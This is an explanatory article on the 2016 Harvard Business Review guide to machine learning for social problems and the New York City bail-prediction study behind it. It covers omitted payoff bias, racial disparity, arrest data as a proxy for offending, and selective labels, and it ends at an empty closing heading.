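# Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan's 2016 guide to solving social problems with machine learning

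## The article, its readers and the bail study behind it

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan published "A Guide to Solving Social Problems with Machine Learning" in *Harvard Business Review* in December 2016. The article is about applying machine learning to public problems. In machine learning, a program derives a rule for making predictions from past examples instead of following a rule that a programmer wrote. The article draws mainly on a study in which the three authors and two colleagues compared an algorithm's predictions with the bail decisions of judges in New York City.

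Kleinberg is a computer scientist at Cornell University. Ludwig and Mullainathan are economists. In 2016, Ludwig was at the University of Chicago and Mullainathan was at Harvard. Ludwig helped found Chicago's Crime Lab, which works closely with government agencies to turn research into practice, according to the university's Becker Friedman Institute. Mullainathan works mainly on behavioral economics, the study of how people actually make decisions, and had been an assistant director of research at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

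*Harvard Business Review* is a magazine for managers, and the article is titled as a guide, so its natural readers are officials and practitioners who must decide whether to adopt an algorithm but will rarely build one themselves. Economists noticed the article too. A World Bank blog included it in a list of links on 9 December, alongside pieces on employment subsidies in Spain and mobile money in Kenya.

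Four lessons from the authors' research matter most to such readers. They should check exactly what the algorithm predicts. They should look for goals that the prediction leaves out, because an algorithm can beat a decision-maker on one outcome and do worse on others, a problem the authors call omitted payoff bias. They should beware of biases hidden in the data, such as selective labels. In the bail study, only defendants whom judges had released could miss court, so the data contain no record of what the jailed defendants would have done. And they should consider the people who will use the algorithm, since a judge is free to ignore its forecasts.

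### Umbrellas and rain dances

All of this assumes that the decision depends on a forecast, which is often not the case. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with two toy examples. A policymaker facing a drought is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, which is worth paying for only if dancing causes rain. Another sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. The umbrella has no effect on the weather, so this policymaker needs to know only how likely rain is. A prediction policy problem is a decision like the second one, which depends on forecasting an outcome rather than knowing what causes it.

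The same paper contains a short formula for the distinction. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome (rain), and π the payoff, which depends on both. Changing the decision changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ (Y) + ∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀

The first term is the direct value of the decision at a given level of the outcome. An umbrella is worth a lot in a downpour and nothing in sunshine, so calculating this term requires a forecast of Y. The last factor, ∂Y/∂X₀, is the causal effect of the decision on the outcome. It is zero for the umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain, so only the forecasting problem remains. A rain dance has no direct benefit, which makes the first term zero and leaves only the causal problem. In general, a decision involves both problems.

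The distinction also affects the choice of statistical method. Economists usually want an unbiased estimate of each variable's effect. But if a regression puts one variable's effect at 4, give or take 10, someone who only wants a good forecast would probably do better to shrink that estimate toward zero, even though this introduces bias. Machine learning methods do this systematically, using the data to set the amount of shrinkage, but the resulting rule does not reliably show what causes what.

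The 2015 paper's worked example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people. The surgery is painful and recovery takes months, so only patients who live long enough afterwards benefit. About 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, but the figure was about 24% among the tenth whom the model ranked as most likely to die. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated giving those patients' operations to eligible, lower-risk patients who had gone without. The swap would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have survived, a drawback that Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge.

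Other researchers took up the idea. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) credits the 2015 paper with introducing the term and lists later applications in health policy, legal decisions and hiring. In 2024, Ludwig, Mullainathan and the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and concluded that each one offered benefits at no net cost to the government. They argued that this justified much more research and careful evaluation, but not necessarily rolling the algorithms out.

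### Why bail fits

Bail was the authors' main example from early on. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, a talk at the Harvard Kennedy School, Mullainathan (2015) used it to illustrate the whole class of such problems. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant outright, set bail, or order detention. Police in the United States make more than 10 million arrests a year, and a stay in New York City's jails lasted about two months on average at the time of the study. Detention takes away defendants' freedom and may hurt their later employment, while release carries the risk that they will not return to court.

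Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan studied these decisions with two computer scientists, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Jure Leskovec. As Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues explain in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), the law makes bail depend on a forecast of what the defendant would do if released, not on guilt or the punishment the offense might deserve. In most places judges weigh both the risk that the defendant will miss court and the risk of a new arrest. New York was one of a handful of states where the law limited judges to the first risk, which lawyers call failure to appear.

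The causal side of the problem is easy, since a person in jail cannot skip a court date, but the judge doesn't know how likely a defendant is to skip one if released. That makes bail an umbrella problem, in which the decision depends on a prediction. Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan contrast it with deciding whether to offer college scholarships to more students, which requires knowing how a scholarship affects the students who get it.

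### The data and the algorithm

The researchers began with 1,460,462 cases from arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Many never reached a bail decision, for instance because the police issued a ticket with a court date or the case ended at the first hearing. Dropping these cases left 758,027 defendants. In the sample the researchers then analyzed, judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear.

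The researchers gave the algorithm much of what a judge has on paper about each defendant: the current charge, prior criminal record (including missed court dates) and age. They did not give it race or ethnicity. Judges also met the defendant and had a recommendation based on a six-item checklist (since replaced by the Release Assessment) from the city's Criminal Justice Agency, a nonprofit. The study therefore compares the algorithm with judges who already had some statistical help.

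The algorithm consists of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions. The first might be whether the person has a criminal record, and the next can depend on the answer. Each branch ends in an estimated probability that the people sorted there will miss court. One small tree forecasts poorly, so gradient boosting adds up many, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The sum can capture combinations of factors that nobody specified in advance. For example, an old missed court date might matter more for one kind of charge than for another.

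Training needs a measure of error. The researchers used

−[y log(m) + (1 − y) log(1 − m)]

where y is 1 if the defendant missed court and 0 if not, and m is the forecast probability. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 90% for someone who then turns up costs about 2.3, while a forecast of 50% costs about 0.7. Misplaced confidence is expensive.

With enough trees, a program can match its training cases almost perfectly by fitting the accidents of those particular cases, which does not help it forecast what the next defendant will do. To guard against this, the researchers chose the number and depth of the trees by splitting the training cases into five parts, fitting the trees on four and checking the forecasts on the fifth, and repeating this until each part had served as the check. They then tested the finished algorithm on hold-out data, meaning cases kept out of training. The main analysis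 used 443,751 cases for training and 110,938 for testing. The researchers also left another 203,338 cases untouched until the final version of the paper, so that they could not tune the algorithm to the test cases, even unintentionally. An official who hears a vendor quote an accuracy figure can ask whether it comes from hold-out data, since a figure from the training cases is a poor guide to accuracy on future ones.

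### What the study found

The algorithm predicted only moderately well on the hold-out data. Given a random released defendant who missed court and another who did not, it assigns the first a higher risk about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure doesn't show whether the algorithm would improve on the judges, because the improvement also depends on how well judges already rank defendants by risk. Even an excellent algorithm would add nothing if their ranking were perfect, though a weak one would still help if they released people at random.

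The researchers therefore looked at how judges treated the defendants the algorithm ranked as riskiest. Judges released 48.5% of the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear, compared with 15.2% of all released defendants. So the judges were not simply picking out the safe people from a group that looked dangerous only in the recorded data. They may still have known the risk and accepted it, and ruling that out takes further tests.

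The best-known numbers come from a simulation in which the researchers ranked all the defendants in the test by predicted risk and released them in order, starting with those at lowest risk. In the published version of the paper, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) report that this rule could cut "crime", which in the New York results means failure to appear, by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate. It could instead cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear.

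A reader who sees only the paper's abstract will probably take "crime" to mean robberies and assaults. The authors used the word for convenience and explained it in a footnote to the working paper. Ashlin Oglesby-Neal's 2017 digest for practitioners, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, was clearer and reported the main gain as a reduction in failures to appear.

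Out of every 1,000 defendants, the judges jailed about 264, and about 113 of those they released missed court. Using the algorithm's ranking to jail the same number, the city would have about 85 people miss court. Or it could keep that figure at 113 and jail only about 154 people. The researchers did not say whether a city should choose either option or something in between, since that depends on how it weighs liberty against missed court dates.

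Both figures hold only if judges follow the ranking every time, but Kleinberg and colleagues say they were not proposing to let an algorithm decide. The figures also depend on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released, which nobody observed. They are best read as estimates of the possible gain under favorable assumptions.

The researchers repeated the exercise on federal data covering 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. Most of these counties ask judges to consider new offenses as well as flight, and "crime" here meant either failure to appear or re-arrest. The simulated gains were smaller than in New York but still large, at 18.8% less crime with the same release rate or 24.5% fewer people in jail with the same crime rate. As in New York, judges released about half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 76.6% of those released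 missed court or were re-arrested. The replication makes it unlikely that the New York result was peculiar to that city's courts, but it is weaker evidence about the simulation's assumptions, because it relies on the same kind of estimate for jailed defendants.

The researchers also tried logistic regression, a standard, decades-old method that adds up a fixed list of factors to produce a probability, and it beat the judges too. The gain from machine learning was 25% larger, which implies that logistic regression would have cut failures to appear by roughly 20%, compared with 24.7% for the boosted trees. The two methods differed most on the riskiest defendants and largely agreed further down the ranking. Of the cases that the boosted trees placed in the riskiest 1%, logistic regression placed only 30.6% there too. Defendants whom only the trees placed in that group missed court 54.4% of the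 time, against 40% for those whom only the regression placed there.

This is encouraging for an agency without a machine learning team, because a tool that any government statistician knows how to use would produce most of the simulated gain. The authors attribute part of the gain to the kind of problem that machine learning had led them to study. Economists had mostly neglected decisions like bail because they were looking for causes.

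## Choosing what to predict, and what a single target leaves out

The bail algorithm forecasts only whether a defendant will miss court. Judges may care about other outcomes, most obviously whether the defendant will hurt someone, so evaluating the algorithm on court attendance alone risks what Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted payoff bias. The "payoff" is the total value of everything that follows from a decision, and missed court dates account for only part of it.

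An invented example shows how the bias can reverse a decision. If released, defendant A has a 30% chance of missing court and a 1% chance of committing a violent offense. For defendant B the chances are 20% and 10%. An algorithm trained on missed court dates ranks A as riskier, so a court that follows it will jail A first. Now suppose that a violent offense counts ten times as much as a missed court date. The expected costs of release are

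A: 0.30 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.40

B: 0.20 × 1 + 0.10 × 10 = 1.20

so the court should jail B first. The factor of ten isn't doing much of the work here. B is the costlier person to release as soon as violence counts for more than about 1.1 times a missed court date.

The same bias can make a good judge look bad. A judge who jails B and releases A makes the better choice but does worse than the algorithm on court attendance, so an agency that looked only at attendance would conclude that the judge needed correcting.

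### Other kinds of crime

New York law required judges to consider only failure to appear, but they may have been weighing danger as well. If so, following the algorithm could have reduced missed court dates but increased violence. To check, Kleinberg and colleagues kept the release rate the same as the judges' and measured re-arrests as well as missed court dates among the defendants the algorithm would release. They then did the same with algorithms trained on other outcomes. The table gives the reduction in each outcome compared with the judges' decisions.

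| Algorithm trained on | Missed court dates | Any re-arrest | Violent re-arrest | Re-arrest for murder, rape or robbery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court dates | 24.7% | 11.1% | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Any re-arrest | 15.0% | 17.7% | 30.9% | 40.9% |
| Murder, rape or robbery | 3.4% | 8.4% | 42.8% | 57.3% |
| Missed court dates or any re-arrest | 19.5% | 17.0% | 27.5% | 35.1% |

The top row shows that an algorithm trained only on missed court dates would also have reduced every kind of re-arrest, which largely resolves the worry about violence. This is because defendants at high risk of missing court also tend to be at high risk of re-arrest. Police re-arrested 62.7% of the released defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, compared with about 26% of all released defendants.

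Every figure in the table is a reduction, so each of these algorithms does better than the judges on all four outcomes. A city can therefore conclude that each does better overall without deciding how many missed court dates equal one robbery.

Choosing between the algorithms requires some agreement about how much each outcome matters. For every 1,000 defendants, switching the target from missed court dates to re-arrest for murder, rape or robbery would mean about 24 more missed court dates and about 6 fewer re-arrests for those crimes. Leaving other outcomes aside, the switch is worthwhile if preventing one such re-arrest matters more than preventing about four missed court dates. Many people would say that it does, but New York law pointed to missed court dates as the target. An official who asks only whether a tool is accurate will not learn that someone chose what it predicts.

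The re-arrest figures need some caution because, like the headline results, they rely on estimates for defendants whom the judges jailed. They also assume that jailing someone prevents the crimes that person would have committed, though another member of a robbery crew, for example, might step in. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that such replacement would make the estimated reductions in re-arrests too large but would not affect the results for missed court dates.

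A judge may hesitate to jail someone who would lose a job or whose children would be left alone, but the researchers had no data on employment or family. For indirect evidence they turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which a random half of sixteen judges received bail guidelines based on statistical forecasts. These judges' decisions matched the guidelines much more often than the other judges' did. Kleinberg and colleagues reason that judges who were already balancing their goals well would have had no use for the guidelines. This evidence is suggestive at best, since judges might also follow official guidelines to be consistent or to avoid blame.

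### Why bail and not sentencing

Sentencing also involves prediction. A judge has a defendant's record and wants to know, among other things, whether the person will offend again, which an algorithm can forecast. But a sentence is also a punishment. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) lists personal culpability, remorse and society's sense of just deserts among the things a sentencing judge considers. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, adds deterrence.

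No dataset records a defendant's remorse. If judges give a lighter sentence to a remorseful defendant with a high risk of reoffending, an algorithm that scores judges on reoffending will count this as a mistake. The researchers could not have repeated their bail test on sentencing, because they could not have checked whether the algorithm did worse on retribution. They chose bail because the law requires judges to base that decision only on a prediction, which leaves fewer goals to omit, and the data covered most of those.

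The difference matters to an agency that has a bail tool and is considering using its scores at sentencing. The forecast may be just as accurate there, but it covers a much smaller part of the decision. Ludwig and Mullainathan warn that giving judges a forecast of only one consideration can distort the result. They also think a recommendation is more misleading than a forecast when many other factors matter, because it looks like a judgment on the whole case.

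### Racial disparity

Racial equity is another goal that a forecast of missed court dates leaves out. In 2014 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, warned that data-driven tools might worsen disparities in criminal justice. An algorithm that isn't given race can still worsen them, because other information, such as a criminal record, can be correlated with race.

In the New York data, 82.0% of defendants were Black or Hispanic, as were 88.9% of the people whom judges jailed. Among the people the algorithm would have jailed, the share was 90.1%. Kleinberg and colleagues call this difference very small given the sampling error, but the algorithm would not have reduced the disparity by itself.

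They then changed the release rule but not the forecasts. They ranked white, Black and Hispanic defendants separately by predicted risk and jailed people from the top of each list, but stopped jailing Black or Hispanic defendants once that group reached a set share of those jailed. The overall jailing rate stayed the same. They tried three limits on that share. The first matched the racial mix of the defendants the judges had jailed. The second matched each group's share of all defendants, which makes release rates equal. The third and strictest used whichever of those two shares was lower for each group.

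| Release rule | Reduction in missed court dates | Black share of those jailed | Hispanic share of those jailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | – | 57.3% | 31.6% |
| Algorithm, no limit | 24.7% | 59.8% | 30.2% |
| Same mix as judges | 24.6% | 57.3% | 31.6% |
| Equal release rates | 23.0% | 48.8% | 33.2% |
| Strictest limit | 22.7% | 48.8% | 31.6% |

Requiring equal release rates across groups would only slightly increase missed court appearances, from about 85 per 1,000 defendants under the unconstrained algorithm to 87, compared with 113 under the judges. It would have a larger effect on who goes to jail. For every 1,000 defendants, about 22 fewer Black defendants would be in jail than under the judges, but about 4 more Hispanic defendants and 18 more from other groups, mostly white. The total number in jail would not change, so the requirement reduces disparity partly by jailing people whom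 the judges would have released.

Even under the strictest limit, failures to appear are well below the judges' level, so a city could use some of that gain to jail fewer people instead. This is why Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan claim that crime, jailing and racial disparity can all fall together.

The limits raise a legal difficulty, however, because they take race into account even though the forecasts ignore it. In effect, they set a different risk threshold for each group. Ludwig and Mullainathan discuss such thresholds among design choices that could make algorithms fairer, and acknowledge that current law prohibits some of these choices. The table is therefore evidence that the trade-off is mild, but an official should get legal advice before copying the method.

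### What an arrest measures

A more basic objection is that police records show whom the police arrested, which is not the same as who broke the law. The labels on risk scores can hide this difference. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a randomized trial of a pretrial score in Utah in which "new criminal activity" meant an arrest or citation for an offense that can lead to jail.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) explains the consequences with a simplified model. Suppose people in two neighborhoods offend at about the same rate, but the police patrol one more heavily. Residents there are more likely to be arrested, so adding the neighborhood to an algorithm improves its forecasts of arrests. It can also make the forecasts of actual offending worse, because the algorithm then rates those residents as higher risk when they are only more heavily policed. Testing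 on hold-out data would not reveal the problem, since those data also record arrests rather than offenses.

How far arrests misrepresent offending depends on the offense. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) reports ample evidence that members of racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offenses, where the police go looking for violations. Arrests for violence may be less biased. Victims' reports and arrest data show roughly the same racial make-up among violent offenders, but according to the paper, it is still unclear whether re-arrest is a reliable stand-in for reoffending.

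The objection applies less to the bail study's main result, because its outcome is missed court dates. But the algorithm relies heavily on past records, which policing affects, and someone the police frequently arrest has more court dates to miss. The standard of equal release rates also takes the pool of defendants as given. If the police arrest too many Black residents, a jail whose racial mix matches the pool will also hold too many. The reductions in re-arrest are reductions in arrests, and crime may not have fallen as much. The claim that everything can improve together is therefore fairly strong when "crime" means missed court dates and weaker when it means offending.

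Biased records also make it hard to measure how much accuracy is lost when fairness rules are applied. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) examined data on COMPAS, a commercial risk score that courts and parole boards use. Critics of fairness rules say the rules make forecasts less accurate and so endanger the public. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that these critics measure accuracy against re-arrest. If re-arrest exaggerates the risk that Black defendants pose, part of the apparent loss in accuracy comes from correcting that error. The logic is sound, but the size of the correction is hard to establish because, as they note, no reliable data exist on who commits crimes.

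Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest remedies such as training on serious offenses, where officers have less discretion, or on convictions instead of arrests. They also argue for giving the algorithm data on race, using an invented city where half of all arrests of minority residents are false and every arrest of a white resident is justified. Two past arrests then represent, on average, one real offense for a minority resident and two for a white resident. An algorithm without data on race has to treat the two records alike, but one with that data may learn that the minority resident's arrests are weaker evidence of future risk. This works well if the algorithm is predicting missed court dates. If it is predicting re-arrest, false arrests will affect the outcome too, and the algorithm will learn to predict them.

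### When the outcome can be changed

Bail is purely a prediction problem only when the choice is between jail and release. A city can also send defendants a reminder, pay their bus fare or assign someone to supervise them. It doesn't know in advance how well these measures work, and it can't find out from a forecast of who will miss court.

Reminders are the simplest case. For *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (2025), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 5,709 clients of the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California. About half received text messages seven days, three days and one day before each court date. According to the trial's 2023 preprint, judges issued arrest warrants against 12.1% of clients without reminders and 9.7% of those with them for missing their first court date, a drop of about a fifth. The published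 paper reports that reminders reduced the share of clients jailed over missed court dates from 6.6% to 5.2%. The messages cost about 60 cents per defendant per case.

Earlier trials of text reminders gave mixed results. In one, the reminder group had slightly more warrants, though that difference could easily have been chance. But *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020) reports that in New York City, a clearer summons form and text reminders cut missed court dates by 13% to 21%, with 30,000 fewer arrest warrants over three years.

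A drop of a fifth is close to the 24.7% in the bail simulation, and it comes from an experiment. The two figures involve different defendants and different measures, so they don't show which approach works better. A city could use both, and reminders are cheap enough to send to everyone without any forecast. The city would then need to update its algorithm, because one trained on cases from before the reminders would overestimate the risk of releasing defendants.

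Forecasts look more useful when help is expensive and an agency must choose who gets it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that agencies often choose on the wrong basis. Let Y(0) be 1 if a defendant would miss court without help and 0 otherwise, let Y(1) be the same with help, and let X be what the agency knows about the defendant. A risk score estimates

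E[Y(0) | X]

which is the chance of missing court without help. The benefit of helping is

E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]

and the two can rank people differently. To take an invented case, supervision might lower one defendant's chance of missing court from 60% to 55% and another's from 30% to 10%. The first defendant is riskier, but supervision would do four times as much for the second.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with data from Cook County, Illinois, which for a time recommended supervised release, in practice electronic monitoring, for defendants whose risk scores passed a threshold. They estimate that supervision reduced missed court dates somewhat more among riskier defendants, which supports the county's rule. But the effect varied considerably by race and was larger on average for white defendants, so people with similar scores could be monitored in the same way but benefit quite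 differently. They say these estimates are not enough for a firm policy recommendation. They also accept that an agency may have good moral reasons to help the people at greatest risk first, and that effects are much harder to estimate than risks.

Sometimes it is better to help more people than to choose them more accurately. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) used a mathematical model and records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers to study agencies that try to find the people in greatest need. At the accuracy typical of existing systems, being able to screen slightly more people generally helped an agency find more of the neediest than a comparable improvement in prediction did. The result assumes that a false alarm does no harm, which is close to true for an unnecessary interview at a job center. It does not carry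 over to detention, because an unnecessary stay in jail can cause someone to lose their job.

Ludwig and Mullainathan had already accepted part of this criticism in 2021. They complained that justice agencies often assign social programs by predicted risk of crime when they should estimate who would benefit. But they blamed the people who design and buy algorithms, and rejected the view that machine learning is unsuited to criminal justice. They call algorithms fragile because a few poor choices about the target, the data or how judges see the results can ruin them. They see racial bias as largely a case of omitted payoff bias, because the builders aimed for accuracy when society also wanted fairness. They add that an algorithm is easier to audit and correct than a biased person.

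The bail study supports this reply, since changing the release rule removed the gap in release rates with little downside. The reply is less convincing where designers have no good option, as when a tool is meant to predict offending but only arrests are on record. "Poor design" could also describe almost any failure, including the decision to build a forecasting tool at all. Ludwig and Mullainathan also had a stake in the question, having helped to develop New York City's current bail tool. Still, they do not claim that good design is the norm. Agencies often buy algorithms from vendors who know far more about the product than they do, and no regulator demands trials like those the US Food and Drug Administration requires for new medicines.

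## Missing outcomes: testing an algorithm against the judges

The bail data record outcomes ("labels") only for defendants whom judges released, a problem called selective labels. This would matter little if judges jailed defendants at random, but they may act on things they see in the courtroom that the data don't record.

An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose that 100 young defendants look the same on paper. In court, 40 of them show a warning sign, perhaps a gang tattoo, that only the judge sees. If released, 60% of those 40 would reoffend, compared with 10% of the other 60. The judge jails the 40 and releases the 60, of whom 6 reoffend.

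The algorithm has outcomes for 60 young defendants, 6 of whom reoffended. It learns a rate of 10% and recommends releasing all 100. If the court did so, 24 defendants with the warning sign would reoffend along with the 6 without it, so the true rate is 30%. The 10% rate depends on the judge's good decisions and would no longer hold if the court followed the algorithm instead.

Hold-out data would not reveal the error, because the hold-out cases come from the same courtroom and also have outcomes only for people the judge released. About 10% of those people reoffended, as the algorithm predicted. A vendor could truthfully say the forecasts were accurate on cases the algorithm had never seen.

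De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, put the problem in terms of probabilities. Let Y be 1 if the defendant would reoffend, X the information on record, and D be 1 if the judge releases the defendant. A court wants to know

P(Y = 1 | X)

but an algorithm trained on released defendants estimates

P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1)

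In the example, the first is 30% and the second is 10%.

An algorithm can also overestimate risk in the cases with missing outcomes. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, where staff decide which calls to investigate and the data contain outcomes only for those calls. The researchers altered the records so that staff correctly dismissed all but the most worrying calls. An algorithm trained on the investigated calls then overestimated the risk in the dismissed ones, and testing it on investigated calls alone did not expose the problem. The problem was much smaller in the unaltered records, so selective labels do more damage in some settings than in others.

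### Lenient and strict judges

If the algorithm jails a defendant whom a judge released, the outcome of either decision is known, because the bail records show whether the defendant missed court and someone in jail can't miss court. The outcome is missing only when the algorithm releases a defendant whom a judge jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore designed a comparison in which the algorithm only jails additional defendants.

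The comparison relies on New York City's court schedules, which largely determine which judge hears a case. The researchers grouped cases by borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, and used the 577 groups with at least five judges. Within each group, lenient and strict judges should see similar defendants. As a check, the researchers used defendants' recorded characteristics to predict their chance of missing court, and found no sign that this prediction varied with the judge's leniency.

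They then divided the judges in each group into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants. The algorithm selected more defendants to jail from those these judges had released, riskiest first, until as many were jailed as under a stricter fifth of judges. The researchers compared the remaining failures to appear with those under the stricter judges. Every outcome they needed was on record, because the lenient judges had released everyone the algorithm was choosing from.

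The table shows the results. All figures are relative to the most lenient fifth.

| Judges | Extra jailing, in percentage points | Cut in failures to appear | Extra jailing the algorithm needs for the same cut | Algorithm's cut with the judges' extra jailing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 6.6 | 9.9% | 2.8 | 20.1% |
| Third | 9.6 | 13.7% | 4.2 | 26.9% |
| Fourth | 13.5 | 20.6% | 6.8 | 34.9% |
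| Strictest fifth | 22.3 | 30.7% | 11.2 | 49.8% |
| Average of the four | 13.0 | 18.7% | 6.3 | 32.9% |

On average, the stricter judges jailed 13.0 percentage points more of their defendants, and their defendants had 18.7% fewer failures to appear in court. Choosing whom to jail by predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 6.3 points more, or a 32.9% reduction by jailing the full 13.0 points more.

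The comparison also tests whether judges knowingly accepted the risk when they released almost half of the riskiest 1% of defendants. If they did, stricter judges should jail those defendants first. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have jailed only people from the riskiest 12.0% of defendants to reach their higher jailing rate than the most lenient fifth, but only 33.2% of the extra people they jailed came from that group. The judges ranked defendants differently from the algorithm, and the failures to appear show that the algorithm's ranking was better.

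Kleinberg and colleagues also tested whether the algorithm benefits from the most lenient judges' skill. If these judges are unusually good at spotting warning signs, the people they release would be safer than their records suggest. An algorithm trained only on those releases would then underestimate the risk of people released by stricter judges. When the researchers trained one this way, its forecasts were about right.

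This is the study's strongest evidence that judges could do better, because it doesn't require guessing what anyone in jail would have done. It is still a simulation, since no judge was using the algorithm's ranking. It also can't show what would happen if a city released people whom even the most lenient judges would jail. It most closely resembles a policy of warning judges when they are about to release a high-risk defendant. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that, if judges always obeyed, enough warnings to raise the jailing rate by one percentage point would cut failures to appear by nearly 5%.

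### Filling in the missing outcomes

The headline simulation, which produced the 24.7% cut in failures to appear, goes further by re-ranking all defendants, so it releases some whom the judges jailed. The researchers imputed the missing outcomes for those people, estimating them from the observed outcomes of similar people. They split the training cases in half, using one half to build the ranking and the other to estimate the missing outcomes. This prevents chance patterns in one half from influencing both the ranking and the estimates.

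Splitting the data does not solve the problem of hidden warning signs. In the invented example, imputation would assign the 40 jailed defendants the 10% rate of the 60 released ones, which repeats the original mistake. If judges were jailing people for good reasons that the data don't contain, the simulated gains are too large.

Kleinberg and colleagues give two reasons to think this doesn't explain away their result. One is that most of the gain comes from jailing high-risk people whom the judges released, and whose outcomes are on record. Much less comes from releasing low-risk people whom the judges jailed, whose outcomes have to be imputed.

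The other test measures how much the gains shrink if the imputed outcomes are wrong. Defendants whom even the most lenient judges would jail may be more likely to miss court than their records suggest. If their risk is twice the algorithm's estimate, the cut in failures to appear shrinks from 24.7% to 21.2%, and if it is three times the estimate, to 18.4%. In the worst case, where all of these defendants would miss court, the reported cut is 14.4%, or 58.3% of the original gain, and the reduction in jailing falls from 41.9% to 18.5%, or 44.2% of the original gain.

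The worst-case assumption is very pessimistic about the people whom lenient judges jail. If the judge in the invented example were one of the most lenient, the test would assume that all 40 defendants with the warning sign would reoffend, giving an overall rate of 46% instead of the true 30%. But for defendants whom a strict judge jailed and a lenient one would have released, the test still uses the algorithm's ordinary estimate, which is reasonable only if cases reach judges more or less at random.

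The exact size of the surviving gain is also uncertain, because the figures in the 2017 working paper are inconsistent. Its table gives a worst-case rate of about 105 failures to appear per 1,000 defendants, compared with 113 under the judges, which is a cut of about 7.5%, not 14.4%. The table's worst-case jailing rate of 23.4% is only about 11% below the judges' 26.4%. The algorithm still does better than the judges on either set of figures, but an official should not rely on the claim that about half of the gain survives in the worst case.

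### Testing judges one at a time

The bail study mostly pools judges, which can hide differences in what they want and what they know. One judge may be reluctant to jail young people, for instance, while another is good at reading defendants. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test that allows for such differences. Under this test, a judge is making systematic prediction mistakes if no reasonable combination of preferences and private information could explain their decisions.

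The test avoids imputation by calculating the highest rate at which a judge's jailed defendants could have missed court. Take an invented group of defendants with similar records. Lenient judges release 90% of the group, and 9% of the whole group are released and miss court. Even if all of the 10% in jail would also have missed court, the rate for the group can't exceed 19%. A stricter judge who sees similar people releases only 60% of them, and 6% of the whole group are released and miss court. The highest possible rate among the 40% whom this judge jails is therefore

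(9% + 10% − 6%) / 40% = 32.5%

Suppose the same judge releases people from another group, of the same race and age, and 45% of them miss court. The judge is releasing riskier people while jailing safer ones. No level of tolerance for risk can explain that, and neither can a hidden warning sign, because the 32.5% is already a worst-case figure.

In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) report that five to eight of the 25 judges who heard the most cases in their sample (20% to 32%) failed the test, depending on which characteristics the researchers allowed to affect a judge's preferences. These figures include a correction for the failures that would occur by chance when testing so many judges. In the bail study's simulation, the algorithm beat all 25 of the judges with the largest caseloads. The two results are compatible, since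 a judge can pass Rambachan's test and still make mistakes, but they show how much of the simulated advantage depends on stronger assumptions.

The clearest mistakes all involved defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk. Judges treated these two groups as more alike than they were. For defendants in the middle, the researchers found no decisions they could definitely call mistakes.

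Rambachan estimated the effect of replacing the judges who failed the test with an algorithm, using a measure that combines failures to appear with unnecessary detention and assumes the worst about missing outcomes. Letting the algorithm decide only the lowest- and highest-risk cases did at least as well as the judges, and up to 20% better. But the results could be up to 25% worse than the judges' if it decided every case, depending on how much weight society puts on unnecessary detention. The headline simulation, which re-ranks everyone, may therefore be a poor model for a real policy.

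Rambachan's test has to assume that some facts about a defendant, such as past missed court dates, are relevant only to risk. If every fact could also affect how much a judge minds jailing that person, some set of preferences would explain any pattern of decisions. But the assumption could make a reasonable judge look mistaken. For example, a judge might be reluctant to jail defendants with family responsibilities, who might also find it harder to get to court. The findings are also not an independent replication, because they use the same New York cases from 2008 to 2013. The state changed its bail law substantially in 2019, so judges may no longer make the same mistakes.

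### How builders treat jailed defendants

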